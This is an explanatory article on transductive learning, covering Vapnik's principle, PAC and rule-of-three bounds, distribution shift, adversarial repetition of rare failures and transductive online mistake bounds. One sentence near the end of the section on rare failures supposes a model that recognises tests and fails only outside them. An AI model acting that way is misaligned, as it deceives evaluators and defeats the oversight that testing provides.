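# Transductive learning and access to the deployment distribution: when unlabelled test inputs help a model avoid failures

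## What is transductive learning, and what does access to deployment inputs mean?

Transductive learning is a form of machine learning in which the learner receives both training examples and the inputs it will have to label. A training example is an input, such as a scan or an email, paired with its correct answer, called its label. The other inputs come without labels. The learner uses them together with the training examples to produce labels for only those inputs. In inductive learning, the more familiar kind, the learner sees only the training examples and produces a general rule, which its users then apply to later inputs.

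W. E. Johnson's *Logic* (1924) already distinguished between inferring a generalization from particular cases and inferring other particular cases from them. In statistics, Hartley and Rao proposed in 1968 to search through the possible labels of the test points for those that made their model most likely, as Chapelle, Schölkopf and Zien recount in *Semi-Supervised Learning* (2006). Vladimir Vapnik, one of the founders of statistical learning theory, developed the idea in the 1970s and gave it its present name in the mid-1990s.

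Transductive learning matters in practice because anyone who runs a model collects deployment inputs, which are the inputs a model receives in use, without their correct answers. These inputs are usually plentiful and easy to collect, while each label may require an expert's time or a laboratory experiment. Their value depends a good deal on when the learner gets them and how much they differ from its training inputs.

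### Learning an interval on a line

Suppose a vial of vaccine stays usable if it is stored between two temperatures, but nobody knows what they are. A laboratory has tested four vials and found that those stored at 3 and 6 °C were usable and those stored at −2 and 13 °C were spoiled. These four are labelled data. Clinics hold another four vials that nobody has tested, stored at 4, 8, 10 and 15 °C. Their temperatures are unlabelled data.

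The hypothesis class is the set of rules from which a learner may choose. Here it consists of all intervals on the temperature scale, each standing for the rule that vials inside it are usable and vials outside it are not. This class is infinite but not rich. One measure of richness is the VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, which is the size of the largest set of points that the rules in the class can label in every possible way. For intervals it is two. Given the points 4 and 8, an interval can contain both, only 4, only 8, or neither. Three points cannot be labelled in every way, because no interval contains the outer two and leaves out the middle one. Richness matters because if a class can match any labels on a large set of points, matching the labels the laboratory reported is no evidence in its favour.

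The problem is realizable if some rule in the class makes no errors. If one vial stored at 5 °C could be usable and another stored at 5 °C spoiled, no interval would be right about both, so the problem would not be realizable. The version space is the set of rules that agree with every label seen so far. After the four laboratory tests, it contains every interval whose lower limit lies between −2 and 3 °C and whose upper limit lies between 6 and 13 °C.

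Every interval in the version space contains 4 °C, so the clinics' vial at that temperature is usable, and none contains 15 °C, so the vial at 15 °C is spoiled. Some of the intervals contain 8 °C and others don't, and the same is true of 10 °C, so the vials at those temperatures can't yet be classified.

### Vapnik's case for transduction

An inductive learner might place each limit halfway across its gap, at 0.5 and 9.5 °C. Its rule then gives an answer for every temperature on the scale, although the clinics asked about only four. In *Transductive Inference for Estimating Values of Functions*, Chapelle, Vapnik and Weston object that estimating a function means estimating its values at every point of a continuum, which is more than the task requires and perhaps more than a small sample can support. Vapnik (2006), in *Noninductive Methods of Inference*, generalised the objection into the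 principle "do not solve a more general problem as an intermediate step". It implies that someone who needs a classification rule should not first estimate the whole input distribution, and that someone who needs labels for given points should not first estimate a rule.

Once the deployment inputs are known, the smaller problem has a finite number of possible answers. Two intervals that give all eight vials the same labels are interchangeable for the clinics, and Vapnik puts them in one equivalence class. An interval contains either an unbroken run of neighbouring points or none, so the intervals form only 37 equivalence classes, out of 256 possible labellings of the eight points. The laboratory's results rule out all but three of the 37 classes. Either both doubtful vials are usable, or only the one at 8 °C is, or neither is.

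Among the remaining classes, Vapnik recommends the one with the largest margin, meaning the one whose boundaries can stay farthest from every point, labelled or not. Above 6 °C, the gaps between points are two degrees (6 to 8), two degrees (8 to 10) and three degrees (10 to 13). The last gap is the widest, so the upper limit goes there and both vials count as usable. The inductive rule, with its limit at 9.5 °C, would have classed the vial at 10 °C as unusable. The laboratory results are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the position of the untested vials.

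Nothing so far shows that the new answer is better, and for vaccines there is little reason to think it is. Clinics set their refrigerators without regard to the chemistry of spoilage, so a gap in the recorded temperatures is no evidence of where spoilage begins. In other problems, such as recognising handwritten digits, a gap can help locate the boundary. Chapelle and colleagues note that a shape exactly between a 0 and a 1 would be a very elongated zero, which hardly anyone writes, so the boundary is likely to lie in the sparse region between the two crowded ones. More generally, they say that unlabelled inputs can help only if the distribution of inputs carries information about the labels. If it carries none, unlabelled inputs don't improve predictions and can even make them worse.

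Vapnik also reports results from a 2001 competition, in which entrants had to predict the biological activity of 634 molecules after training on 1,909 labelled ones. The winning entry reached an accuracy of 68.1%. A support vector machine, a method that separates two classes by the widest possible margin, reached 74.5% when trained inductively and 82.3% when it also used the unlabelled test molecules. Vapnik credits the second gain, which is larger than the first, to the new philosophy of inference, but the figures don't establish this. A transductive method may do better because it avoids the harder general problem, or simply because it has more data, even if those data are unlabelled. Chapelle and colleagues found ample evidence for the second explanation and, in 2006, knew of no experiment that isolated the first.

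Their book ends with a dialogue between three invented researchers, one of whom attacks the principle. This researcher argues that any transductive method already contains a general rule, because one could take each possible input in turn, add it to the training set as the only unlabelled point, and record the label that comes out. If a general rule is that easy to get, transduction cannot be the easier problem. The defender replies that the argument fails as soon as there is more than one unlabelled point. In the vial example, if the clinics had sent only the vial at 10 °C, the widest gap would have run from 6 to 10 and the vial would have counted as spoiled. When the vial at 8 °C is there too, the vial at 10 °C counts as usable, so no single fixed rule gives both answers.

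The sceptic's second argument is harder to dismiss. As the test points multiply, they eventually cover the whole domain, so transduction turns into induction. On Vapnik's view the problem should then become harder, yet it is odd that extra information would have that effect. The third researcher suggests that the limit is induction plus full knowledge of the input distribution, which may well be easier than plain induction, provided, as before, that this knowledge is relevant to the labels.

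Either kind of learner can be converted into the other fairly easily. *Transductive Robust Learning Guarantees* (2021) explains that a transductive method that works with a single test input can be rerun on each new input as it arrives, while one that needs a batch can use some training examples, set aside for the purpose, as its test inputs.

### Neighbouring settings

Training inputs come from the training distribution, P, and the inputs the model receives in use come from the deployment distribution, Q. Four settings differ in which unlabelled inputs the learner has and what it must produce.

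| Setting | Labelled examples | Unlabelled inputs | What the learner delivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inductive learning | from P | none | a rule for all inputs |
| Semi-supervised learning | from P | a further sample from P | usually a rule for all inputs |
| Transductive learning | from P | the inputs that need labels | labels for those inputs |
| Unsupervised domain adaptation | from P | a sample from Q | a rule for inputs from Q |

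Mohri's lecture slides, *Transduction*, distinguish inductive, semi-supervised and transductive learning by which points the learner makes predictions for. Inductive and semi-supervised learners predict for all points, most of them unseen, while a transductive learner predicts only for its test sample. In the notation of *Explicit Learning Curves for Transduction and Application to Clustering and Compression Algorithms* (2011), a transductive learner has m labelled pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₘ, yₘ) and u unlabelled inputs xₘ₊₁, …, xₘ₊ᵤ, and its only task is to label those u inputs.

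*Stability Analysis and Learning Bounds for Transductive Regression Algorithms* (2009) describes two ways that theorists formalize this. In the first, the pool of m + u inputs is fixed, and the only randomness is in which m of them receive labels. In the second, the labelled and unlabelled inputs are all drawn independently from one distribution. In both versions the two groups differ only by chance, so P and Q are the same, and neither version covers cases where they differ. Unsupervised domain adaptation covers those cases. For example, a developer might have labelled examples from one user's email and unlabelled inputs from another user's.

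A method's name is a poor guide to what it does. The best-known "transductive" method, the transductive support vector machine, produces a rule that covers the whole input space, so the sceptic in the dialogue classifies it as semi-supervised and inductive learning, and the defender partly concedes. For someone who wants to avoid failures, the name matters less than which inputs the learner had access to and whether it had them early enough to help prevent those failures.

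### Four kinds of access

The fullest form of access is to the exact batch of inputs that need predictions. In the drug-discovery competition, competitors could see all 634 molecules before making any predictions. If some molecules look unlike anything in the training set, the chemist can test those first and catch any wrong predictions before anyone relies on them. The inputs in a batch can also be related to each other. Vapnik's favourite example is the postal code on an envelope, where one person wrote all the digits, so a clear 7 helps identify a smudged 7. The third researcher in the dialogue points out that these digits are not independent draws from everyone's handwriting, and the defender replies that transduction is probably most useful in such cases.

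More often a developer has a separate sample from the same source. For example, a hospital about to adopt a diagnostic model may give its developers last year's scans, without the diagnoses, although the model will be used on scans of future patients. The developers can use this sample to prevent problems before the model is used on any patient, but only problems that appear in the sample. If the hospital later buys a new kind of scanner, last year's scans won't warn them of problems with its images.

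When inputs arrive in a stream, a model gets access to them one at a time. A spam filter, for example, has to sort each message on arrival, using only that message and the earlier ones. It can adapt to a new style of advertising after a few dozen examples and so prevent errors on the rest. It has no earlier examples of the style when the first such message arrives, but a filter that can abstain may still avoid an error by leaving a doubtful message for the user to sort. *Learning by Transduction* (2013) describes how to make a prediction for a single test point and attach a measure of confidence to it.

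The last kind of access comes after the model has already acted on the inputs. For example, a bank's fraud model passes or blocks each card payment within seconds, and analysts review the log at the end of the month. They may find a group of payments unlike anything in the training data, but by then the bank can only correct mistakes, not prevent them. How much it can correct depends on the decision. It can release a blocked payment, but it can seldom recover money that has gone to a thief. The log can still serve as a separate sample for next month's model, as long as next month's payments resemble this month's.

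### Three kinds of shift

That resemblance often fails. As early as the 1970s, Vapnik and a colleague used transduction to classify the patients of one medical clinic with data from another. In his chapter of the book by Chapelle and colleagues, he reports that transduction improved performance significantly, but he gives no figures and says that this sort of adaptation is not easy to formalize. Later work made this easier by specifying what differs between P and Q.

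Under covariate shift, some inputs become more or less common, but the correct answer for each input stays the same. If a heatwave strains the clinics' refrigerators, for example, once-rare vials stored at 8 to 12 °C become common. The conditions that spoil a vial are the same, but far more vials now fall in the range where the laboratory's four tests did not settle whether a vial is spoiled. The same rule that was adequate in winter may therefore do badly in August.

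Under label shift, the classes change in frequency but the inputs within each class look the same. During an influenza outbreak, for example, a larger share of patients with a cough have influenza, but influenza and colds each cause the same symptoms as before. Many of those symptoms fit either illness, so a patient who has them is more likely to have influenza than a month earlier, and a model that learned the old proportions will miss cases.

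Under concept shift, the correct answer for the same input changes. If the manufacturer alters the vaccine so that it keeps at up to 12 °C, a vial stored at 10 °C that would have spoiled under the old formula is now usable. The clinics' thermometers may still record the same temperatures as last year, in which case no number of unlabelled readings would reveal the change. This is why methods for correcting a shift generally assume one of these kinds of shift and exclude the others.

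## Why do average-case guarantees say little about rare failures?

An average-case guarantee bounds a model's expected error rate on inputs from a stated distribution. A model can meet that bound and still make terrible mistakes, as long as the inputs that cause them are uncommon. A rare failure is an error on inputs so infrequent that a labelled test set of ordinary size probably contains none of them, so a model with such a fault will usually get the same test results as a model without it.

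### The PAC guarantee

The standard guarantee in learning theory is called PAC, short for "probably approximately correct". A learner receives n labelled examples, drawn independently from the training distribution P, and produces a rule. The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the rule's expected error on a new input from P is at most ε. "Probably" refers to δ, the chance that the training sample is so unrepresentative that the learner picks a bad rule. "Approximately correct" refers to ε, the share of new inputs that the rule may get wrong.

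The proof is short if the problem is realizable and the hypothesis class contains a finite number of rules, M. Take any rule that errs on more than a share ε of P's inputs. It agrees with one random training example with probability below 1 − ε, and with all n of them with probability below (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). There are at most M such rules, so the chance that any of them survives training is at most M·e^(−εn). Setting this equal to δ gives

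ε = (ln M + ln(1/δ)) / n.

With a million rules, 10,000 examples and δ = 5%, ε is about 0.17%. For infinite classes such as the intervals, the VC dimension replaces ln M, and the error again shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n.

The derivation depends only on how often P produces an input that exposes the error. In the vaccine example, suppose that vials spoil above 9 °C but the learner has set its upper limit at 12 °C. Its rule is wrong about every vial stored between 9 and 12 °C. If only one vial in 100,000 falls in that range, the rule's error is 0.001%, a hundredth of what an ε of 0.1% allows. PAC limits the share of vials in the range, but not the width of the range or the harm that a spoiled dose does to a patient.

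### Average, count and worst case

Suppose a model for reading chest scans has an expected error of one in 10,000 on scans from P. A hospital that needs results for 1,000 particular scans cares more about how many errors that batch contains. The expected number is 0.1, but about 90% of such batches contain no errors, 9% contain one, and the rest contain more.

A model's worst-case error doesn't depend on how often the input that causes it appears. If the model would miss a tumour on even one possible scan, its worst case is a missed tumour, whether such a scan turns up daily or never.

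Inductive bounds such as PAC bounds concern the expected error over a whole distribution, while transductive bounds concern the average error on a particular set of u test points. For this reason, El-Yaniv and Pechyony (2014) conclude in *Transductive Rademacher Complexity and its Applications* that the two are not quantitatively comparable. Their transductive bound adds a slack term of order 1/√min(m, u) to the training error, where m is the number of labelled points, so the slack is large if either m or u is small. A small batch therefore loosens the bound even when labels are plentiful, which they find somewhat surprising. This happens because a single error in a batch of 100 changes the error rate by a whole percentage point, so nobody can predict the rate precisely.

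One mistake in a batch of u inputs is an error rate of 1/u, so a bound on the batch's error rate rules out every error only if it is below 1/u. For a batch of 10 million scans, the bound must be below one in 10 million.

### What 10,000 clean tests rule out

Labelled tests fall far short of that. Suppose a developer tests the finished model on 10,000 fresh scans from P and finds no errors. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of finding no errors is (1 − p)^10,000, which is about 5% when p is 3 in 10,000. The developer can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, 10 million further scans from the same distribution would produce about 3,000 failures.

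Statisticians call the general form, an upper limit of 3/n after n trials without a failure, the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) attribute the rule to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, and others also credit a 1981 note by Louis. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of methods in drug safety, the rule's origin is unknown and it first appeared in the medical literature in 1975.

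Eypasch and his fellow surgeons applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder. None of the series reported a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. Yet the upper limit on the risk of such an injury still ranged from 0.4% to 12% per operation, depending on the series. The surgeons called it premature or even irresponsible to recommend a procedure based on a single study of this kind.

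The rule also applies to subgroups, but the limits are much weaker. If only 50 of the 10,000 test scans came from children, getting through them without a failure would only limit the failure rate for children to about 6%. To bound the overall rate at one in 10 million, the developer would need to test the model on 30 million labelled scans without a failure, three times as many scans as the model will read in use.

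The figure of 3,000 failures is an upper limit, not a forecast. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) gives an example in which the two differ widely. A new contrast agent for X-rays has caused no serious reaction in 167 patients, while the old agent caused one in about 0.15% of patients. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8%, twelve times the old agent's rate. Someone who had expected the new agent to be about as risky as the old one, with a 95% chance that its risk was below 0.75%, would estimate the risk at 0.022% after seeing these results, with a 95% upper limit of 0.11%.

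They also warn against using the upper limit in other calculations as if it were a cautious estimate, because it can make a disease look less likely than it is. In their example, a newborn was the first baby to test positive for a metabolic disorder after about 13,000 correct negatives. Her chance of having the disorder came out at 1.8% with the rule of three's upper limit as the false-positive rate, and at 5.3% with a rate that took account of what experts knew about the test.

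A developer with a long record of similar models may therefore reasonably expect far fewer than 3,000 failures. That confidence comes from the record, and the 10,000 tests can't replace it if the model is of a new kind. There is also no neutral starting point to use instead. Winkler and colleagues found that when no failure has occurred, the usual ways of expressing ignorance before seeing the data lead to very different limits.

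### The same calculation with every input in hand

Now give the developer the fullest form of access. All 10 million scans are available before anyone relies on the model's answers. Experts label 10,000 of them, chosen at random, and the model turns out to be right about every one. Suppose that it is wrong about k scans in the whole pool. The probability that the experts' sample misses all k is

C(10,000,000 − k, 10,000) / C(10,000,000, 10,000),

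where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. This is the zero-error case of a formula that *Explicit Learning Curves for Transduction and Application to Clustering and Compression Algorithms* takes from Vapnik's work, the hypergeometric distribution, which governs sampling without replacement.

We can estimate its size from the chance that the sample contains no bad scans. Each bad scan has a 99.9% chance of being left out, so the chance that all k are left out is close to 0.999ᵏ. This is still 5% when k is about 3,000, and the exact formula gives 2,993 as the largest k for which the chance is at least 5%. Nearly 3,000 bad scans may therefore remain among the 9,990,000 unlabelled scans, practically the same number as before.

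The formula uses only counts, so seeing all the inputs made no difference. Sampling without replacement lowers the limit noticeably only when the experts label a large share of the pool. If they label 10,000 of 20,000 scans, each bad scan has a 50% chance of going unlabelled, and at most four can remain, with 95% confidence. To rule out even one bad scan among 10 million with the same confidence, they would have to label more than 95% of the pool.

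The developer does gain a result that applies to these very scans, because the only element of chance is which of them the experts label. The pool may differ from the training data in any way, but the labelled scans must be a random sample of the pool. If the labels come from another hospital's scans instead, the calculation no longer applies.

This calculation applies to a single finished model that made no errors on the labelled scans. General bounds for transductive learners must also cover learners that choose among many rules and make some errors on the labelled data, and these bounds are much looser. *Explicit Learning Curves* derives one from a 1974 inequality by Serfling. For the same pool, with one candidate rule and no errors on the labelled scans, it allows an error rate of 1.2%, or errors on about 120,000 scans. In El-Yaniv and Pechyony's bound, the slack alone is about 6%, before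 accounting for the richness of the hypothesis class.

The unlabelled inputs do have a use in both papers. In an inductive bound, the learner must fix its hypothesis class, and any preferences among the rules in it, before seeing the data. A transductive learner can first look at the whole pool without labels. If the scans form clear clusters, it can favour rules that give all the scans in a cluster the same label. The Serfling bound contains a term ln(1/p(h)), where p(h) is the weight the learner gave to rule h before seeing any labels, so the bound is tighter for rules with larger weights. This helps only if the clusters match the diagnoses.

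### One error, repeated

A model with a low average error rate on the test distribution P can still fail often in deployment if the deployment distribution Q puts much of its weight on the inputs that the model gets wrong. If no input is more than w times as common under Q as under P, the error rate under Q is at most w times the error rate under P. Without such a limit, a model that errs on one input in a billion under P can err on every input under Q.

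Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) point out in *Beyond Perturbations* that an adversary can make Q this unfavourable by finding one input that a classifier gets wrong and repeating it. A spammer who discovers one explicit image that passes a filter can post it a thousand times, and the filter's error rate on those posts is 100%. This holds even if the problem is realizable and the hypothesis class has a small VC dimension, so a better PAC guarantee does not prevent this attack.

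An attacker can find rare failures even by random search. If a filter fails on one image in 100,000, a test set of 10,000 images has about a 90% chance of containing no failure. A spammer who submits images at random needs 100,000 attempts on average to find one, which is a modest number for an automated script. The spammer also doesn't have to label the images, because a post that stays up shows that the filter has failed.

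Repetition can also arise without an adversary. A system trained on lung scans from before 2019 has seen no case of COVID-19 and may miss the abnormalities it causes. When the disease spreads, the hospital receives many similar scans. Goldwasser and colleagues note that such scans may each look normal but be suspicious as a group. Detecting the group requires examining the deployment inputs together.

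They imitated the spammer in an experiment with handwritten lower-case letters. After training a classifier, they found test letters it misclassified and repeated them many times in the test set. Earlier selective classifiers, which may abstain on doubtful inputs, cannot guard against this however robust they are, because they decide when to abstain without using the unlabelled test inputs. If such a classifier accepts a misclassified letter once, it will accept every copy. The researchers' algorithm, Rejectron, uses the unlabelled test inputs to decide which of them to reject.

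### Rare in training, or rare everywhere

The COVID-19 scans were absent from the training data but common during deployment. Other failures are rare in both, and deployment inputs help much less with those.

Suppose a model fails on images from a certain type of scanner, which produced one in a million of the training scans. A labelled test set of 10,000 scans from P has only a 1% chance of including such an image. But the new hospital uses that scanner for one scan in 20, so a sample of 100 of its scans has a 99% chance of including at least one, and a radiologist who labelled the sample would very probably discover the problem. Even without labels, the developer may notice that a twentieth of the hospital's scans look unlike the training scans. The developer would still need labels to find out whether the model is wrong about them, but would know which scans to label first.

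Now suppose the model fails on patients with an unusual anatomy, who make up one in a million at both hospitals. Over 10 million uses, it will fail about ten times. A sample of 10,000 deployment scans has only a 1% chance of containing such a patient, no better than the original test set. A developer with the full batch has all ten scans, but an expert labelling scans at random would have to check about a million to find one. Comparing the two hospitals' scans doesn't help either, because these patients are equally rare in both. The developer needs some other clue, such as the scan's odd appearance.

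A failure that is rare in both training and use can become common in use within a day. Before a spammer finds an image that gets past a site's filter, that image is rare, and a log of the previous month's posts would probably not contain it. A day later, it may be among the most common images on the site. Failures could also become common after testing if a model could recognise tests and failed only outside them.

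## Do test inputs help when the distribution has not changed?

If deployment inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs, seeing them in advance barely reduces the number of labels a learner needs in the worst case. It helps more when the arrangement of the inputs carries information about the labels, and can help a great deal when the learner sees the correct answer after each prediction.

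### The worst case in PAC learning

The hardest problems in PAC learning stay hard even for a learner that knows the input distribution exactly. Theorists construct these problems from a shattered set, a set of points that the hypothesis class can label in every possible way. Knowing the labels of some of these points therefore doesn't help the learner predict the labels of the others.

Suppose a pharmacy wants a model that predicts whether a drug is safe to take with alcohol. It stocks 101 drugs, and the learner can't rule out any combination of answers in advance. One drug accounts for 99% of customers' questions, and each of the other 100 accounts for one question in 10,000. The learner gets 10,000 labelled questions. Each rare drug has a 37% chance of not appearing among them, so about 37 of the rare drugs will have no label. The learner can only guess the answers for these, and on average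 half of its guesses will be wrong. Each of these drugs comes up about 100 times in the next million questions, so the wrong guesses lead to about 1,800 errors.

Suppose the learner sees all million questions in advance. It can count exactly how often each drug comes up, but the counts are no evidence of which drugs are safe, so it still makes about 1,800 errors. It can also see which questions concern drugs it has no label for, and a pharmacist could answer those instead. The PAC guarantee does not reflect this benefit, because it requires the learner to answer every question.

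*Minimax Lower Bounds for Realizable Transductive Classification* (Tolstikhin and Lopez-Paz, 2016) turns this kind of argument into a lower bound for a hypothesis class of VC dimension d, m labelled examples, and a test batch at least as large as the training set. For every transductive learner, there is some realizable problem on which its expected error on the batch is at least (d − 1)/(16m). For the pharmacy that is 0.06%, about a third of the 0.18% in the example. An algorithm that Steve Hanneke published in 2015 achieves an error of order d/m without looking at the test inputs, provided that all inputs are independent draws from one distribution. Seeing the batch can therefore improve the worst-case error by at most a constant factor. Tolstikhin and Lopez-Paz conclude that transduction is in general as hard as induction, which is a reason to doubt that Vapnik's smaller problem would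 need fewer labels.

A learner might still gain on easier distributions. Ben-David, Lu and Pál (2008), in *Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help?*, examined this by giving one learner perfect knowledge of the input distribution, which is more than any sample could provide. For thresholds and unions of intervals on a line, with a smooth distribution, this knowledge reduces the number of labels needed by at most a constant factor, such as two. They conjectured that something similar holds for every hypothesis class and every distribution.

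The vaccine vials show where a factor of two can come from. After the laboratory's tests, the doubtful vials, at 8 and 10 °C, could both be usable, both be spoiled, or be usable at 8 °C and spoiled at 10 °C. A learner that gives both the same label may be wrong about both, while one that puts the limit between 8 and 10 °C is wrong about at most one. The general method, which Ben-David and colleagues credit to Matti Kääriäinen, is to choose the rule at the centre of the version space, using the unlabelled inputs to measure how much the rules disagree. It needs no assumption about gaps or clusters, and its choice here differs from Vapnik's recommendation, which put the limit above 10 °C.

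However, *Unlabeled Data Does Provably Help* (Darnstädt, Simon and Szörényi, 2013) shows that for some classes, knowing the distribution reduces the number of labelled examples needed by more than a constant factor. One is the class of projections, in which each rule labels a string of bits by copying one particular bit. The reduction depends on the detailed structure of the class, not only on its VC dimension.

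### When clusters match the labels

Most practical methods rely on the cluster assumption that inputs in the same cluster tend to have the same label. The boundary between the classes should then run through a region with few inputs. If all inputs in a cluster have the same label and the learner can identify the clusters, one labelled example per cluster is enough to label the rest.

Suppose an editor is sorting articles into football and cookery and has labelled one of each. The football article contains the word "striker". An unlabelled article contains "offside", which appears in neither labelled article, so an inductive learner has no basis for classifying it. But if many other unlabelled articles contain both "striker" and "offside", a learner that sees them can infer that this one is probably about football.

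Thorsten Joachims's transductive support vector machine, published in 1999, exploits links like this one. Where an ordinary support vector machine fits its margin to the labelled examples alone, Joachims's version also treats the labels of the test inputs as unknowns, and it minimises

½‖w‖² + C Σ ξᵢ + C* Σ ξⱼ*

over both the boundary and those labels. The first term is small when the margin is wide. Each ξᵢ measures how far labelled example i intrudes into the margin or across the boundary, each ξⱼ* does the same for test input j, and C and C* set the penalties. The cheapest boundary is usually one that passes between groups of test inputs.

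A batch of u inputs has 2ᵘ possible labellings, far too many to check. The program therefore starts from an ordinary support vector machine's labels and swaps pairs whenever that lowers the total, while gradually raising C*. It also fixes the share of positive labels in advance, since otherwise it could often get a wide margin by putting every test input in the same class. The search can stop at a labelling that is better than similar ones but not the best overall.

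How much clusters help depends on how many labels the learner has. In *Unlabeled data*, Singh, Nowak and Zhu (2008) compare this number with the width of the gap between clusters. Whatever the width, a learner with enough labels can find the boundary without unlabelled inputs. But for any fixed number of labels, some problems have a gap so narrow that a learner without unlabelled inputs fails, while one that knew the clusters would make few errors.

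Ben-David and colleagues also showed that, under one strict version of the cluster assumption, knowing the clusters reduces the number of labels needed by at most a factor equal to the number of input dimensions. This limit rules out any saving when the input is a single temperature, but allows a large one when it is an image with thousands of pixels.

### Causes and effects

In 2012 Bernhard Schölkopf and colleagues proposed a way to predict when unlabelled inputs will be informative. They argued that if the input causes the label, the process that generates inputs is normally independent of the process that turns them into labels, so studying the first reveals nothing about the second. If the label causes the input, the distribution of inputs is a mixture of the distributions that each label produces, and its shape may reveal what the labels are.

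Storage temperature causes spoilage, so by this argument a thousand more temperature readings would not help locate the limit. In handwriting, the label causes the input. A writer decides to write a 7 and then produces the shape, so the shapes cluster by digit. Many diagnoses are similar, because the disease causes the symptoms.

The argument assumes that the two processes are independent, but people can make them dependent. If clinics know the safe range and keep their refrigerators inside it, the recorded temperatures will stop near its edges. A gap in the readings is then evidence of where spoilage begins, even though temperature causes spoilage and not the reverse. When the label does cause the input, the inputs may be informative, but a learner can still draw the wrong conclusion from them.

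### When clusters mislead

Suppose a blood marker averages 0 in healthy people and 4 in ill people, and half of the people tested are ill. Each group's values follow a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 1 among the healthy and 2 among the ill. This looks ideal for a cluster-based method, since each group forms a single clump and the illness causes the marker to rise.

The best place to divide the groups is at about 1.7, where the two curves cross. The fewest people are at about 2.4, because beyond the crossing the healthy curve still falls faster than the ill curve rises. Ben-David and colleagues, who constructed this example without the medical setting, give an error of about 0.17 for the best cut and 0.21 for the cut at the lowest density. Each figure is the sum of the two groups' error rates, so the errors amount to about 8.5% and 10.7% of everyone tested.

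The difference is worse than it looks, because the extra errors are all missed illnesses. The misplaced cut misses 21% of ill people, compared with 12% for the best cut, though it reduces false alarms among the healthy from 5% to 1%. More unlabelled results would only help the learner locate the wrong cut more precisely. A learner that used only labelled results would need fairly few of them to do better.

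In another of their examples, both groups have a standard deviation of 1 and their averages are 0 and 2. The combined distribution has a single peak at 1, where the best boundary lies, so a learner that looks for a sparse region will avoid the right answer. In a third example, the cut at the lowest density makes twice as many errors as the best one. The learner can't discover any of this from unlabelled inputs, because the same inputs would be compatible with labels that change where the density dips.

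### When labels arrive after each prediction

In the talk *Optimal Mistake Bounds for Transductive Online Learning*, Shafer (2025) gave the short answer that unlabelled data are not useful for classification in PAC learning but are useful in online learning.

Online learning proceeds in rounds. In each round the learner receives an input, predicts its label, and then sees the correct label. Theorists usually let an adversary choose the inputs and labels. The adversary can choose each label after seeing the prediction, as long as some rule in the hypothesis class fits all the labels so far. Theorists count the learner's mistakes over all rounds.

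Each threshold on temperature classifies vials as usable up to some limit and spoiled above it. If the learner does not know in advance which vials will arrive, the adversary can begin with one at 8 °C. If the learner predicts "usable", the adversary declares it spoiled and next presents a vial at 4 °C. If the learner now predicts "spoiled", the adversary declares it usable and presents one at 6 °C. The adversary keeps choosing a temperature between the warmest usable vial and the coldest spoiled one. If temperatures can be arbitrarily precise, such a temperature always exists, so the learner is wrong in every round.

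Now suppose the adversary has to list a million different temperatures before the game begins. The limit can fall below all of them, above all of them or between any two neighbours, so there are only 1,000,001 possible labellings. For each vial, the learner can predict the label, usable or spoiled, that most of the remaining labellings give it. Each wrong prediction rules out at least half of the remaining labellings. Twenty errors would leave at most 1,000,001/2²⁰, or about 0.95, labellings, but the correct labelling is never ruled out. The learner therefore makes at most 19 errors in a million rounds.

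No learner can guarantee fewer than 19 errors. Hanneke, Moran and Shafer (2023), in *A Trichotomy for Transductive Online Learning*, describe an adversary that lists the middle temperature first, then the two quarter points, then the midpoints of the four remaining gaps, and so on. It can force one error at each of these levels, and a million temperatures are enough for 19 full levels.

The learner gains because it can see the list. Chase, Hanneke and colleagues (2025) point out in *Optimal Mistake Bounds for Transductive Online Learning* that an adversary that fixed the list in advance but kept it secret could force a deterministic learner to make just as many mistakes as one that chose inputs during the game. The adversary could simulate the whole game beforehand and write down the inputs it would have chosen.

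### The Littlestone dimension

Nick Littlestone, who introduced this game in 1987, found the number that determines how many mistakes an adversary can force when the learner does not see the inputs in advance. The definition uses a binary tree with an input at each branching point and one branch for each of the two possible labels. The hypothesis class shatters the tree if, for every path from top to bottom, some rule in the class gives the labels along that path. The Littlestone dimension, d, is the largest number of levels in a tree that the class shatters. The adversary can force d mistakes by starting at the top of such a tree and always taking the branch the learner did not predict. Littlestone also gave an algorithm that never makes more than d mistakes.

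The VC dimension is the depth of the deepest shattered tree in which every branching point on the same level has the same input. The Littlestone dimension is defined the same way, except that the next input can depend on the labels so far, so it is at least as large. For thresholds on a continuous scale, the VC dimension is one and the Littlestone dimension is infinite.

Hanneke and colleagues proved that when the learner receives the list of n inputs in advance, the number of mistakes can grow with n in only three ways.

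| Hypothesis class | Example | Mistakes without the list | Mistakes with the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite VC dimension | every possible rule on a continuous scale | n | n |
| Finite VC dimension, infinite Littlestone dimension | thresholds on a continuous scale | n | order log n |
| Finite Littlestone dimension d | thresholds on a dial with 1,000 settings (d = 9) | at most d | at most d, sometimes far fewer |

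The middle row follows from the same majority vote. A class with finite VC dimension v can label n inputs in at most about (en/v)ᵛ ways, where e is about 2.718, so halving that number at each mistake allows only about v log(n/v) mistakes. The row includes some widely used classes, such as halfspaces, which divide the input space with a flat boundary (Hanneke, Raman and colleagues, 2024, *Multiclass Transductive Online Learning*). The same paper extends the three-way result to problems with an unlimited number of possible labels.

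If no rule in the class fits all the labels, theorists count how many more mistakes the learner makes than the best rule. When the learner has the list and the class has a finite VC dimension, this excess grows roughly as √n. It can grow in proportion to n for thresholds if the learner doesn't have the list.

### How much the list can save

When d is finite, the list can reduce the number of mistakes only by a limited amount. Shai Ben-David, Kushilevitz and Mansour posed the problem in 1995, and by 1997 they had found classes for which two thirds of d mistakes are enough and had proved that every class needs at least order √(log d). Hanneke and colleagues raised this lower limit to order log d in 2023. Chase and colleagues then settled the question up to constant factors by proving that, even with the list, the adversary can force at least order √d mistakes for every class, and that order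 √d is enough for some classes. Without the list, the adversary can force d mistakes for every class.

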